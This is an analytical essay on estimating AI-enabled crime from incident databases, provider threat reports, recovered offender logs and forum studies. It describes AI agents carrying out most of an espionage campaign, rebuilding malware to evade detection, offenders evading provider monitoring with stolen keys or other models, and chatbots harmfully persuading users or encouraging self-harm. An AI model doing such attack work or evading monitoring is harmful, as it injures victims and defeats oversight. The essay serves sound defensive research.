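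The AI Incident Database's editors call *China Targets AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scandals with New Crackdowns* an "editorial challenge" because the news reports behind it describe several unrelated cases. One man sold software for cheating in computer games and made more than ¥6.29 million. Another animated a business owner's face to get past a government app's facial recognition. A group posing as overseas students on dating platforms extorted more than ¥1 million. The editors reconstructed each case in a note, but the database still counts them as one incident, dated to the day a newspaper published its summary.

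The OECD's software even turns statistics into entries. Its entry *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) covers fraud around the world, and the summary lists "$893 million in US losses" as a notable incident. *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) covers an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026) covers a security company's annual report, and *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026) consists largely of experts' warnings about the year ahead.

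Invented figures show what this does to an estimate. Suppose a database has three entries on invoice fraud.

| Entry | Victims | Total loss | Loss per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company pays a false bill | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| A gang defrauds 40 sports clubs | 40 | $60,000 | $1,500 |
| A bank publishes its yearly total | 5,000 | $30,000,000 | $6,000 |
| All three | 5,041 | $30,080,000 | $5,967 |

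Dividing the total loss by the number of entries gives about $10 million per incident, 500 times what the worst-hit victim lost. Dividing by the number of victims gives about $6,000, a sensible average that isn't typical of either the company or the clubs. The 41 victims in the first two entries may also be among the bank's 5,000. The table has no usable figure for the number of gangs, since ten gangs or a thousand could be responsible for the bank's total.

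Counting news reports instead of entries makes the problem worse. The espionage campaign has 34 reports in the AI Incident Database and the Hong Kong bank fraud has six, which reflects how interesting journalists found them. The database also lets editors group a new case under a known one as a "variant" if the causes, harms and AI system are the same. This keeps the collection readable, but the number of entries may stop rising just as a form of misuse becomes routine.

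An analyst can fix some of this by labelling each entry as a victim, an operation or a statistic before counting anything. The analyst can then use victim entries to estimate the loss per success, and operation entries to estimate how many targets one actor approaches. Statistics are best kept separate as a check on the final total.

### What researchers have found in such records

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google studied the first period in which chatbots and image generators were widely available. They gathered media reports from January 2023 to March 2024, using a tool that monitors millions of social media pages, blogs and news sites, along with a manual keyword search. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant cases, 191 remained. Two authors independently read every report and discussed their disagreements.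 For each case they recorded the tactic and, where the report allowed it, the actor, the goal and the target.

Most of the cases required little technical skill. People used easily obtained tools, chiefly to imitate real or invented people and to fabricate evidence, and most wanted to sway public opinion, commit fraud or make money. These findings were a useful correction when much of the discussion concerned sophisticated attacks, but they reflect the tools of 2023 and early 2024.

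The 191 cases also include demonstrations, so they are not a count of offences. Most of the taxonomy's tactics for attacking AI systems themselves come from researchers testing for weaknesses. Its example of using AI to send messages in bulk is the experiment with letters to state legislators, which is evidence of performance, not of observed use. The taxonomy is a good source of tactics for a crime script, but an analyst who wants to know how common each tactic is should first remove the demonstrations.

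Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two researchers trained together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. They recorded the type of output, the harm, who suffered it and what had gone wrong.

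Most incidents came from the way people used the system, and malicious use was a common cause. Most also harmed people who had not used the system. In an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, Velázquez and colleagues found that the person using the system was usually the one harmed. Li and colleagues take this difference as a sign that generative AI causes a distinct pattern of harm. That is plausible, since a forged video is aimed at somebody else, but some of the difference may come from the earlier team's use of a language model to classify its cases.

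For a threat model, the study is most informative about victims. It is much less informative about damage, because the coders assumed the worst case when a report did not establish whether harm had occurred. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the coders treated the decision as a mistake without knowing whether it was. This approach is reasonable for listing possible harms, but it would inflate any estimate of losses.

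The MIT AI Incident Tracker has a similar weakness in the opposite direction. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each incident from negligible to catastrophic on 13 types of harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* states that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But "negligible" includes incidents for which nobody reported that type of harm, so the ratings don't distinguish an unknown loss from no loss.

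*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) analyzes 167 documented cases from around the world between 2019 and 2025. It uses a version of routine activity theory, which holds that a crime occurs when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Cases rose sharply after 2022, when generative AI tools became publicly available. Over the period, both victims and losses shifted from companies towards individuals.

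The shift is consistent with Cisco Talos's argument that AI makes small victims worth an offender's time, but it is not strong evidence for it, because newspapers may also have become more willing to cover individual victims as the technology became familiar. Either explanation could also account for the timing of the rise.

The study also finds evidence that targeted regulation can reduce exposure to AI-enabled fraud, and gives China as its example. But a country's total depends partly on whether the coder splits reports that contain several cases, such as the Chinese crackdown entry described above. Comparing countries therefore requires a stated rule for splitting reports and a way to tell whether a lower total reflects less fraud or fewer published reports of it.

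### A ledger that grades its evidence

None of these collections indicates how certain it is that AI played a part. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger of cyberattacks since 2023, grades that certainty for each entry. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built it in a few weeks and announced it in November 2026. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), Miessler says he wanted to know how much attackers really use AI, and admits that he has missed some cases and got others wrong. A week later, the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed his readers to the ledger in *Tracking Incidents of Hacking Using AI Tools* (2026), which credits Miessler with the tracking.

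By 17 November 2026 the ledger had 289 entries. Each represents one operation that an AI provider, a security company, a government or the press has described.

| Grade | Entries | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as usage records, recovered prompts or a recording |
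| Strong | 110 | A credible security company or agency infers AI use from traces, such as code that looks machine-written |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim |

The grade rates the evidence that AI was used, not the harm. The ledger lists five attempts in 2024 to impersonate a chief executive with a fake voice or video. The attempt at the password company LastPass is graded confirmed, those at the advertising group WPP, the software company WiseTech and the security company Wiz are graded strong, and the one at Ferrari is only suspected. The offences are much alike but the surviving evidence differs, so an analyst who kept only confirmed cases would be selecting for offences that leave good evidence.

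Confirmation also doesn't require a second source. Of the 289 entries, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. At least 89 of the confirmed entries have no second independent publisher. A provider with usage records is better placed than anyone else to know that an attacker used its model, so one source may be enough for that point. One source is less satisfactory for claims about how much the model accomplished or how much damage the attack did, since outsiders cannot inspect the records.

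The ledger is more consistent than the OECD about what counts as one entry. Its five entries for February 2024, for example, are one for each of five hacking groups that used ChatGPT. But it covers a wider range of subjects than its title suggests, including a fake kidnapping call, romance scams and several cases of "LLMjacking", in which intruders steal paid access to AI models. LLMjacking thieves are at least partly after the AI system itself, so these cases don't fit easily into a threat model about what AI adds to an attack.

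The entries also record how much of the work AI did. In 197 cases it assisted a person, in 67 it worked with some independence and in 25 it ran the attack on its own.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

This is very different from the simple uses that Marchal and colleagues found, but the two records are not directly comparable because theirs covered images, politics and fraud, whereas the ledger concentrates on cyberattacks. The change within the ledger is better evidence, because Miessler applied the same categories to every year. Publishers may have become more eager to report autonomous attacks than ordinary ones, which would exaggerate the rise. That seems unlikely to explain all of it, since the ledger has no autonomous attacks in 2024.

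Miessler keeps a companion index of open-source "harnesses", programs that let a model use hacking tools and carry out a series of actions. It lists 154, of which 14 have appeared in real attacks by 26 groups, and seven of those are linked to confirmed breaches. The index gives analysts a rare chance to compare the tools that exist with those that offenders are known to have used. Treating all 154 as equal threats would be a mistake, but the other 140 may also have been used, since investigators often cannot tell which program an attacker ran.

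### Which parts of a threat model the records fill

| Source | What it can supply | What it tends to leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The method in outline, the kind of victim and sometimes the loss | The actor, often listed only as "scammers", and the order of the steps |
| OECD monitor | Country, industry, type of harm and how independently the AI system acted | The type of offender, the model and the sum lost, none of which users can filter by |
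| AIAAIC | Sudden public events that a person has reviewed | Harm that builds up gradually |
| Marchal and colleagues | Tactics and goals, with some actors and targets | Success rates and the skill of offenders who avoid notice |
| Li and colleagues | Who suffers, and whether the cause was malicious | The size of the loss |
| *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* | Type of victim, country, year and loss | How many offenders there are and how often they try |
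| *AI Hacking Incidents* | What AI did in the attack and how good the evidence is | The number of attempts, and the model in most cases |

In the four-factor estimate, these sources are most useful for the damage per success, if the analyst has sorted out the units. They offer little on the other three factors. A gang that approaches 100 firms and defrauds three may produce one news story, or none. The story seldom mentions the other 97 firms, so the analyst cannot calculate a chance of success. The analyst also cannot count the gangs, because the databases usually describe them as "scammers".

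The OECD adjusts for exposure by comparing AI incidents with all AI news. It reports that incidents have attracted more media attention but have fallen as a share of AI news. This comparison helps analysts avoid mistaking growth in AI coverage for growth in harm, but news volume is the wrong denominator for a threat model. If newspapers publish twice as many articles about AI company profits, the share of incidents falls without anyone being safer. Analysts instead need the rate of misuse per user or per potential target.

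The most awkward gap for AI companies is the missing model name. Mai observed that incident reports rarely specify which model offenders used, and only 119 of the ledger's 289 entries name one. Without the name, nobody can tell whether an attacker got past a provider's safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none. The first case calls for better safeguards, but the provider could have done nothing about the second. A provider can fill this gap for its own models because its records show which model each account used.

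## Misuse records held by AI companies and investigators

Newspaper accounts of invoice fraud usually start with a company that lost money. If the gang used a chatbot, the AI provider's records start earlier, with the first request for a false invoice, and they also cover gangs that never found a victim. Several providers now publish reports that draw on such records. Outside the AI companies, security companies recover logs from offenders' computers, and criminologists read the forums where offenders trade advice.

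### What a provider can see

A provider can read an offender's prompts in order and link them to an account. These records can fill in parts of a crime script that victims never see. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that used ChatGPT in an influence campaign with invented personas. The operators also used ChatGPT to write and polish their internal work reports, which revealed their precautions against exposure.

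The timing of requests can help identify an offender. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said one group of hackers mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic used this pattern as part of its case for linking the group to China.

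A provider also sees failed attempts, which rarely become news and so are missing from counts based on news stories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

A provider sees only how offenders use its own models, so it may know that a gang asked for a false bill but not whether the gang sent it or anyone paid. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that a Chinese influence operator used more than one company's AI. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that more sophisticated offenders may choose open-source models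 or other providers to avoid monitoring.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of offenders. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts in a single operation. In another of Anthropic's cases, one political activist worked for a month using only access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so the activity appeared under the customers' names. Counting each account as one threat actor would therefore count the Alibaba operation thousands of times and miss the activist.

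### The 832 banned accounts

The most useful records for a threat model cover many cases in the same format. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done, extracted the individual actions and matched them to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 attacker aims that ATT&CK lists.

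The team selected these accounts from a larger group that Anthropic banned, because it had enough detail to classify their activity. The percentages therefore describe well-documented offenders, and probably leave out someone who made two vague requests for a virus before Anthropic closed the account. The team does not give the size of the larger group.

| What the account holders used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
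|---|---|
| Developing tools for an attack, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening the target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to another inside a breached network | 6.5% |

The gap between 69% and 6.5% shows where offenders used Claude in their attacks, but not how many of them reached each stage. Some who had Claude write malware may never have broken into a network. Others may have broken in and then worked by hand, with ordinary hacking tools or with another company's model. The figures are good evidence that AI belongs in the preparation scenes of a crime script, but much weaker evidence that it is of little use in the later ones.

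The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, but the mix shifted slightly. Tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while searches for user accounts on a breached system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. Mishcon de Reya takes the fall in phishing as a sign that offenders have moved on to more operationally significant uses. That is possible, but Anthropic's records would look the same if offenders had started writing their phishing messages with a cheaper model elsewhere.

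Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase, but they also point to more offenders with low or middling skill using Claude during live operations, not only to prepare for them.

The 832 accounts cannot establish the team's first key finding, that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, because the team selected the accounts for the quality of the evidence. The proportion of risky accounts could also rise while the total number of offenders fell, for example if safeguards drove away the least determined. To put a growth rate into a threat model, an analyst would need the number of accounts Anthropic banned in each half-year and some measure of how thoroughly it searched.

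### A risk score that adds instead of multiplying

The AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) combines the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional estimates of cyber risk multiply their factors, as the four-factor estimate does, so a zero for any factor makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead.

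They wanted to know which cases deserve defenders' attention, and a product can hide an important case. Suppose someone with clear criminal intent uses Claude to write working malware, and Anthropic finds no victim. Multiplying by an impact of zero would remove the case from view at exactly the moment when the company could still prevent harm. The same problem arises when an inexperienced user produces a dangerous program by accident. There is no intent, but the provider still wants to know that its model can give that much help. (An analyst would have to exclude this accidental case from a misuse estimate.)

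The invented scores below, each out of 10, show the price of adding.

| | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled criminal with new malware and no known victim | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Extortionist who has robbed several firms | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 180 |

Both people get the same total, although only the extortionist has hurt anyone. Guru and colleagues say their scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. An analyst therefore cannot use an ARiES score as the chance of success or the damage per success, and an account that scores 60 does not represent twice the expected harm of one that scores 30. Nor does the rise from 33% to 56% mean that damage rose by the same proportion.

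The score also makes one of the study's findings look stronger than it is. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a breached network scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all accounts, and the team calls such movement the best marker of a high-risk offender. But the score gives heavy weight to techniques of this kind, which explains some of the difference. A firmer test would compare these accounts with the rest on something outside the score, such as the number of victims investigators later confirmed.

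### Reports on notable cases

Providers more often publish individual cases than statistics. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, in which a rival company trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel.

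The cases are good material for crime scripts because they contain far more detail than a news story. One concerns a suspected Russian state operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators had AI agents check whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, rebuild it. A new detection rule may therefore delay such a group for less time than it used to. But because the cases were chosen for being notable, an analyst can't use them to work out which of the seven areas of misuse is most common.

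The cases also give figures for speed, which affects how many attempts each offender can make. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. To measure uplift, an analyst would need to know how long the same theft would have taken the same people without AI. Anthropic describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, but its records begin when an offender opens an account, so the baseline must come from another source.

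Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but only one case, which was distillation, involved its most capable models, the Fable or Mythos class. The report therefore records what offenders did with widely available systems under the safeguards of the time. It provides little evidence of what they could do with stronger models if the safeguards failed.

Google's reports have a wider scope. The November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", covers misuse of Google's own Gemini models and of other companies' tools. It describes a move from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks in which several AI agents work together. The September edition was already subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". Because Google and Anthropic have different customers and investigators,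 their agreement on the direction of change is stronger evidence than two reports from one company would be.

OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), describes a Russian influence operation, which the company calls Dark Clark, and an Iranian one called Bogus Bylines. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for and wrote much of its published research themselves. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real media outlets published under false names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026).

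Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operators of Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. AI saved the operators office work, and the persuasive part of the operation depended on recruiting real people. An analyst who expected AI to write the propaganda would have misjudged how the operation worked.

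Those internal reports reveal the operators' aims and methods, but analysts need to handle them carefully because people who write to a superior have a reason to exaggerate their success. The provider can confirm that an operator claimed to have planted a story, but someone has to find the article to check that a newspaper printed it.

OpenAI also rates the impact of influence operations on a six-point scale. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports ratings of 5 for the Russian operation and 4 for the Iranian one, and notes that OpenAI had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact. Like ARiES, the scale ranks cases, which helps analysts compare operations, but it does not measure harm in units they could add up.

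### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case in any provider's records is the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic labels GTG-1002, which two of the public databases also list. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, two months before the announcement, and found that the hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent. According to the AI Incident Database, Claude reportedly automated 80–90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, breaking in and extracting data.

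Accounts of the outcome differ. CyberScoop wrote that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. The Register, whose coverage is included in the database's entry, reported attempts against about 30 organisations and success in "a small number of cases". The difference greatly affects a threat model's estimate of the chance of success. If three of 30 attempts succeeded, the chance was 10%, whereas CyberScoop's wording implies 100%.

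The 80–90% figure is also easy to misread because people did the hardest part of the operation, which Klein told CyberScoop was building the framework that directed Claude. An operator then entered a target and started the process. People had to check Claude's findings before it went on to the next stage because it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a discovery. Klein estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. In the four-factor estimate, Claude's help would mainly raise the number of attempts that a group of a given size can make.

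Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the published report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to check their systems for an intrusion. He also thought the techniques were standard ones that existing products already detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were.

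Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suspected that the Chinese state hackers behind the campaign wanted Washington to see what they could do, since they have models of their own and a large American provider was likely to notice them. If she is right, the campaign is poor evidence of how state groups normally use AI, because a group that wanted secrecy would make different choices. Her theory is hard to test because the record doesn't include groups that stayed hidden.

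Later publications answer some of these doubts. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 and reported that it had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Yet the group used only 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. It stood out because it linked the techniques together so that Claude could carry out long stretches of an attack. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so a count of techniques would have missed the main feature of the case. Guru's team is discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour.

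In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the operating model had spread to every class of offender it investigated, helped by free software that reproduces much of the same framework. The earlier objection that skilled people had to build the framework is weaker than it was in 2025, because later offenders can download one. The September report also includes indicators of compromise for several operations, which Beaumont had wanted for GTG-1002. One of its cases has some outside support, since Microsoft published its own account in July of a method that the suspected Russian group used to steal data and deliver malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Easterly's questions about errors and human intervention in the original campaign remain largely unanswered.

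### Logs from offenders' own machines

Programs such as Claude Code leave a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos collected many such logs from people it considered malicious and published an analysis in 2026. Because the logs come from whichever tools the person had installed, they can show activity that a single provider would miss. When one offender switched to another provider's model partway through a task, Talos could see that the person finished it, while the first provider's records would have ended at the switch.

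From the logs, Talos also recovered the programs that offenders built, the error messages those programs produced and sometimes the stolen data, so its researchers could tell whether the AI's help was useful.

| Operator | Talos's view of the person's skill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Little understanding of programming | A basic tool, then repeated trouble when improving it |
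| Sender of bulk email | Experienced with email, weak at software | A large working platform with faults that the AI had often caused itself |
| French-speaking thief of login details | Competent operator, modest programmer | Data from 54 targets |
| Brazilian security tester, possibly with permission for some of the work | Junior to intermediate | About 1.9 million passwords tried in one attack, without a login |
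| Operators of an automated framework called Hephaestus | Able to run whole campaigns unattended | A series of break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia |

The failures in this table are as valuable for a threat model as the successes. The French-speaking operator had a list of 9,180 computers to attack. If the program tried all of them, its 54 successes are a rate of about 0.6%. An operator who secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines logged in to 68 of more than 8,800 systems of one kind, or about 0.8%. Attacks that succeed this rarely can still be profitable, because automatically attacking one more computer costs almost nothing.

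In the cryptocurrency case, AI was in use throughout the operator's servers, but the recovered conversations do not connect it with the mining programs. An incident database could easily have recorded the case as an AI-enabled attack, even though nothing in the logs supports that.

Talos found that the models' safeguards gave little protection in the cases it examined. It acknowledged that some of its subjects may have been legitimate security testers, whose requests can look the same as criminals'. Its collection depends on offenders' mistakes, so it leaves out people who protect or wipe their machines, who are likely to be more skilled. Provider records do not have this bias.

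### What offenders tell one another

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examines how offenders decide whether AI is worth using, a stage that neither providers nor Talos can observe well. The data came from Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums and employs one of the three researchers. A search for discussions of malicious AI between January and July 2025 returned 12,707 threads. The researchers hand-coded 163 of these, which contained 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums.

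The researchers interpreted the conversations using diffusion of innovations theory, which divides adoption into stages in which people hear of a new tool, form an opinion, try it, put it to use and then decide whether to keep it. On this scale, most criminals were still at the "experimental curiosity" stage in the first half of 2025. The researchers saw a small core of innovators who were still debating which models to use and for what.

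The most common theme was how to use ordinary commercial models for crime. The second was the market for AI products built for crime, whose buyers were often disappointed. Members mentioned 27 such products, only six of them more than twice. Experienced members dismissed several as scams or as ordinary chatbots under a new name. In another 17.6% of the material, members expressed doubts. They complained about poor code and worried that providers were watching them or that a criminal AI service might steal their data. Some said they also worried about their own jobs.

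These doubts affect the number of actors in a threat model, because an offender who distrusts every seller may keep using old methods for years. Dupont and colleagues cite an MIT Sloan School of Management report that claimed 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled, a figure that security professionals quickly rebutted. The forum evidence from Dupont and colleagues is a reason to doubt such claims, at least for that period.

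The researchers state most of the study's limits themselves. An unknown number of the contributors were probably undercover analysts, members may have kept their best methods private, and an automated search may have missed slang or misread context. The study also left out discussions of sexual images made without consent, one of the best-documented forms of misuse, because the researchers considered them peripheral to the spread of innovation among cybercriminals. The most important limit is that the conversations ended in July 2025, before the GTG-1002 campaign became public and before free attack frameworks had spread as Anthropic describes. They are therefore a good baseline for 2025 but do not describe late 2026 well.

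### Whether skill still matters

Anthropic and Cisco Talos appear to disagree about how much an attacker's skill matters when using AI. One section of Anthropic's September report is titled "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and Guru and colleagues found that a person's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. Talos concluded that what offenders achieve with AI depends largely on the skill they already have. The forum members studied by Dupont and colleagues mostly shared Talos's view when it came to malware, and one said that malware still required advanced technical knowledge. They saw more promise in fraud and in manipulating victims, where a convincing message matters more than good code.

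The sources disagree partly because they can observe different things. The ARiES score depends heavily on what a person asked Claude to do and how much Claude helped. A beginner can request the same malware as an expert and get a similar score. Talos could see whether the malware worked and whether the person could repair it. Skill might therefore have little effect on what people request but a large effect on their results, in which case both findings would be right.

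Anthropic's choice of accounts may also weaken the correlation. The 832 accounts exclude people with too little activity to classify, many of whom were probably beginners. Excluding them narrows the range of skill in the sample, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

The September cases are not a clean test of whether beginners can now do expert work either, since several involve people with training. Two of the operators in a Chinese-speaking group that ran a round-the-clock search for software flaws were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The case of the lone activist with the stolen keys is stronger evidence. The activist developed an attack with Claude on a flaw that nobody had documented and used it to break into at least four websites.

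In these cases, "skill" also covers two different things, technical ability and knowledge of the field. Talos's bulk emailer knew how mail providers treat suspicious senders but could not have written the software. AI did the programming, and he used his knowledge of email to decide what to ask for and to notice when a result looked wrong. The builder of the traffic-flooding tool lacked both and got stuck. Zhang's attributes for describing a threat actor already separate technical sophistication from prior knowledge of the field, and judging by the logs, AI seems to replace technical sophistication more readily. Free frameworks may reduce the need for both, but Talos's cases don't show how much.

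The answer greatly affects an estimate. Suppose 100 skilled offenders and 1,000 novices each make 50 attempts a year, and the skilled ones succeed 3% of the time.

| Assumption about novices with AI | Successes by skilled offenders | Successes by novices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do as well as skilled offenders (3%) | 150 | 1,500 | 1,650 |
| They succeed less often (0.5%) | 150 | 250 | 400 |

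With these invented figures, the two views of skill give totals that differ by a factor of four. A provider's records could help show how many novices there are and how often they try, though the provider would first have to link accounts to people. The success rate has to come from evidence about results, such as recovered logs or confirmed victims, with novices and skilled offenders counted separately.

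## How reported incidents mislead

An analyst who cannot observe results may count reports instead. The number of reported AI incidents has risen steeply, but this alone does not show that misuse has grown. The count can rise because more people use AI, because each use does more harm, or because journalists and companies report a larger share of the harm. To tell these explanations apart, the analyst needs to know how an offence becomes a report and which offences are never reported.

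### Six filters between an offence and a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The paper covers AI incidents of every kind, but each filter removes some form of deliberate misuse.

*Detection* comes first, because people have to notice a harm before they can report it. Espionage often goes unnoticed. A state group that copies a ministry's emails without leaving a trace will not be reported, while a clumsier group may be reported dozens of times.

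*Attribution* requires someone to recognise that AI played a part. A clerk who has paid a false bill may discover that it was false but has no way of knowing whether a chatbot wrote it. Complaints to the FBI show how much AI use can go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues report that the FBI received about 73,000 investment fraud complaints for 2025, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI. But roughly 62,000 of the complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Going by the victims' accounts, 6% of the complaints involved AI, though the share could be 85% or more if every fraud of that type used AI.

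*Recording* means that evidence exists and survives. Calls with a cloned voice often leave none, since few people record phone calls. Evidence in private chats can also be hard to recover. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a case at a New Jersey high school in which students reportedly shared fake nude images of their classmates. The police made little progress because nobody had recovered an image. The case still reached the AI Incident Database, after parents organised meetings and demanded a stronger response.

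*Disclosure* happens only if someone who has the evidence is willing to report it. Sexual blackmail often goes unreported because the victims fear exposure, and companies may pay ransoms quietly.

*Capture* happens when a database picks up the report. An invoice fraud that appears only in a local Brazilian newspaper may never reach a database. Databases can also count the same incident twice. The OECD's software groups articles about an event within a four-day window, so an article about the trial months later may create a second entry.

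The last filter is *scope*, the database's definition of an incident. If a provider closes a gang's account before the gang sends its first false bill, the OECD would class the attempt as a hazard at most. An analyst who counts only incidents would miss it.

Losses at the six filters compound. Suppose a fake advertisement with a celebrity's face has a 90% chance of passing each filter, and a quiet invoice fraud has a 40% chance. About 53% of the advertisements would reach the database, compared with 0.4% of the invoice frauds. If the two offences were equally common, the database would contain about 130 advertisements for every invoice fraud, even if its editors never made a mistake.

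The incidents most easily reported are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously the work of AI, and they happen to English-speaking consumers who have the means to complain. Not every reported case has all these features. Richards and colleagues discuss an entry about a French interior decorator who transferred $850,000 to scammers who had allegedly used doctored pictures to pose as Brad Pitt. The story probably spread more because of the actor's name than because of the size of the loss.

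### One count, three quantities

The reporting rate is the share of real incidents that end up in a given record. A simple identity connects it to the number of reports:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting rate

The invented figures below show what can happen when all three quantities change at once.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
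| Harms per million users | 2 | 1 | × 0.5 |
| Actual harms | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Share reported | 5% | 20% | × 4 |
| Reports | 10 | 60 | × 6 |

Reports rise sixfold while the harm per user halves. The number of actual harms rises by half, so the police have more victims to deal with. A reader could not work out either the rise in harms or the fall in harm per user from the bottom row alone.

Mengesha and colleagues found almost the same pattern in a real case, although it concerned a fault in chatbots rather than misuse. They studied how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support about it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, also a sixfold rise. The team estimated that conversations seeking this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot responded badly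 rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of bad responses therefore fell from about 60% to 33%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the team applied figures that OpenAI had published for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Regardless of those percentages, the sixfold rise was a poor measure of the trend, because half of the 2025 entries were safety tests or general accounts of the problem, not individual cases.

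### What changes the reporting rate

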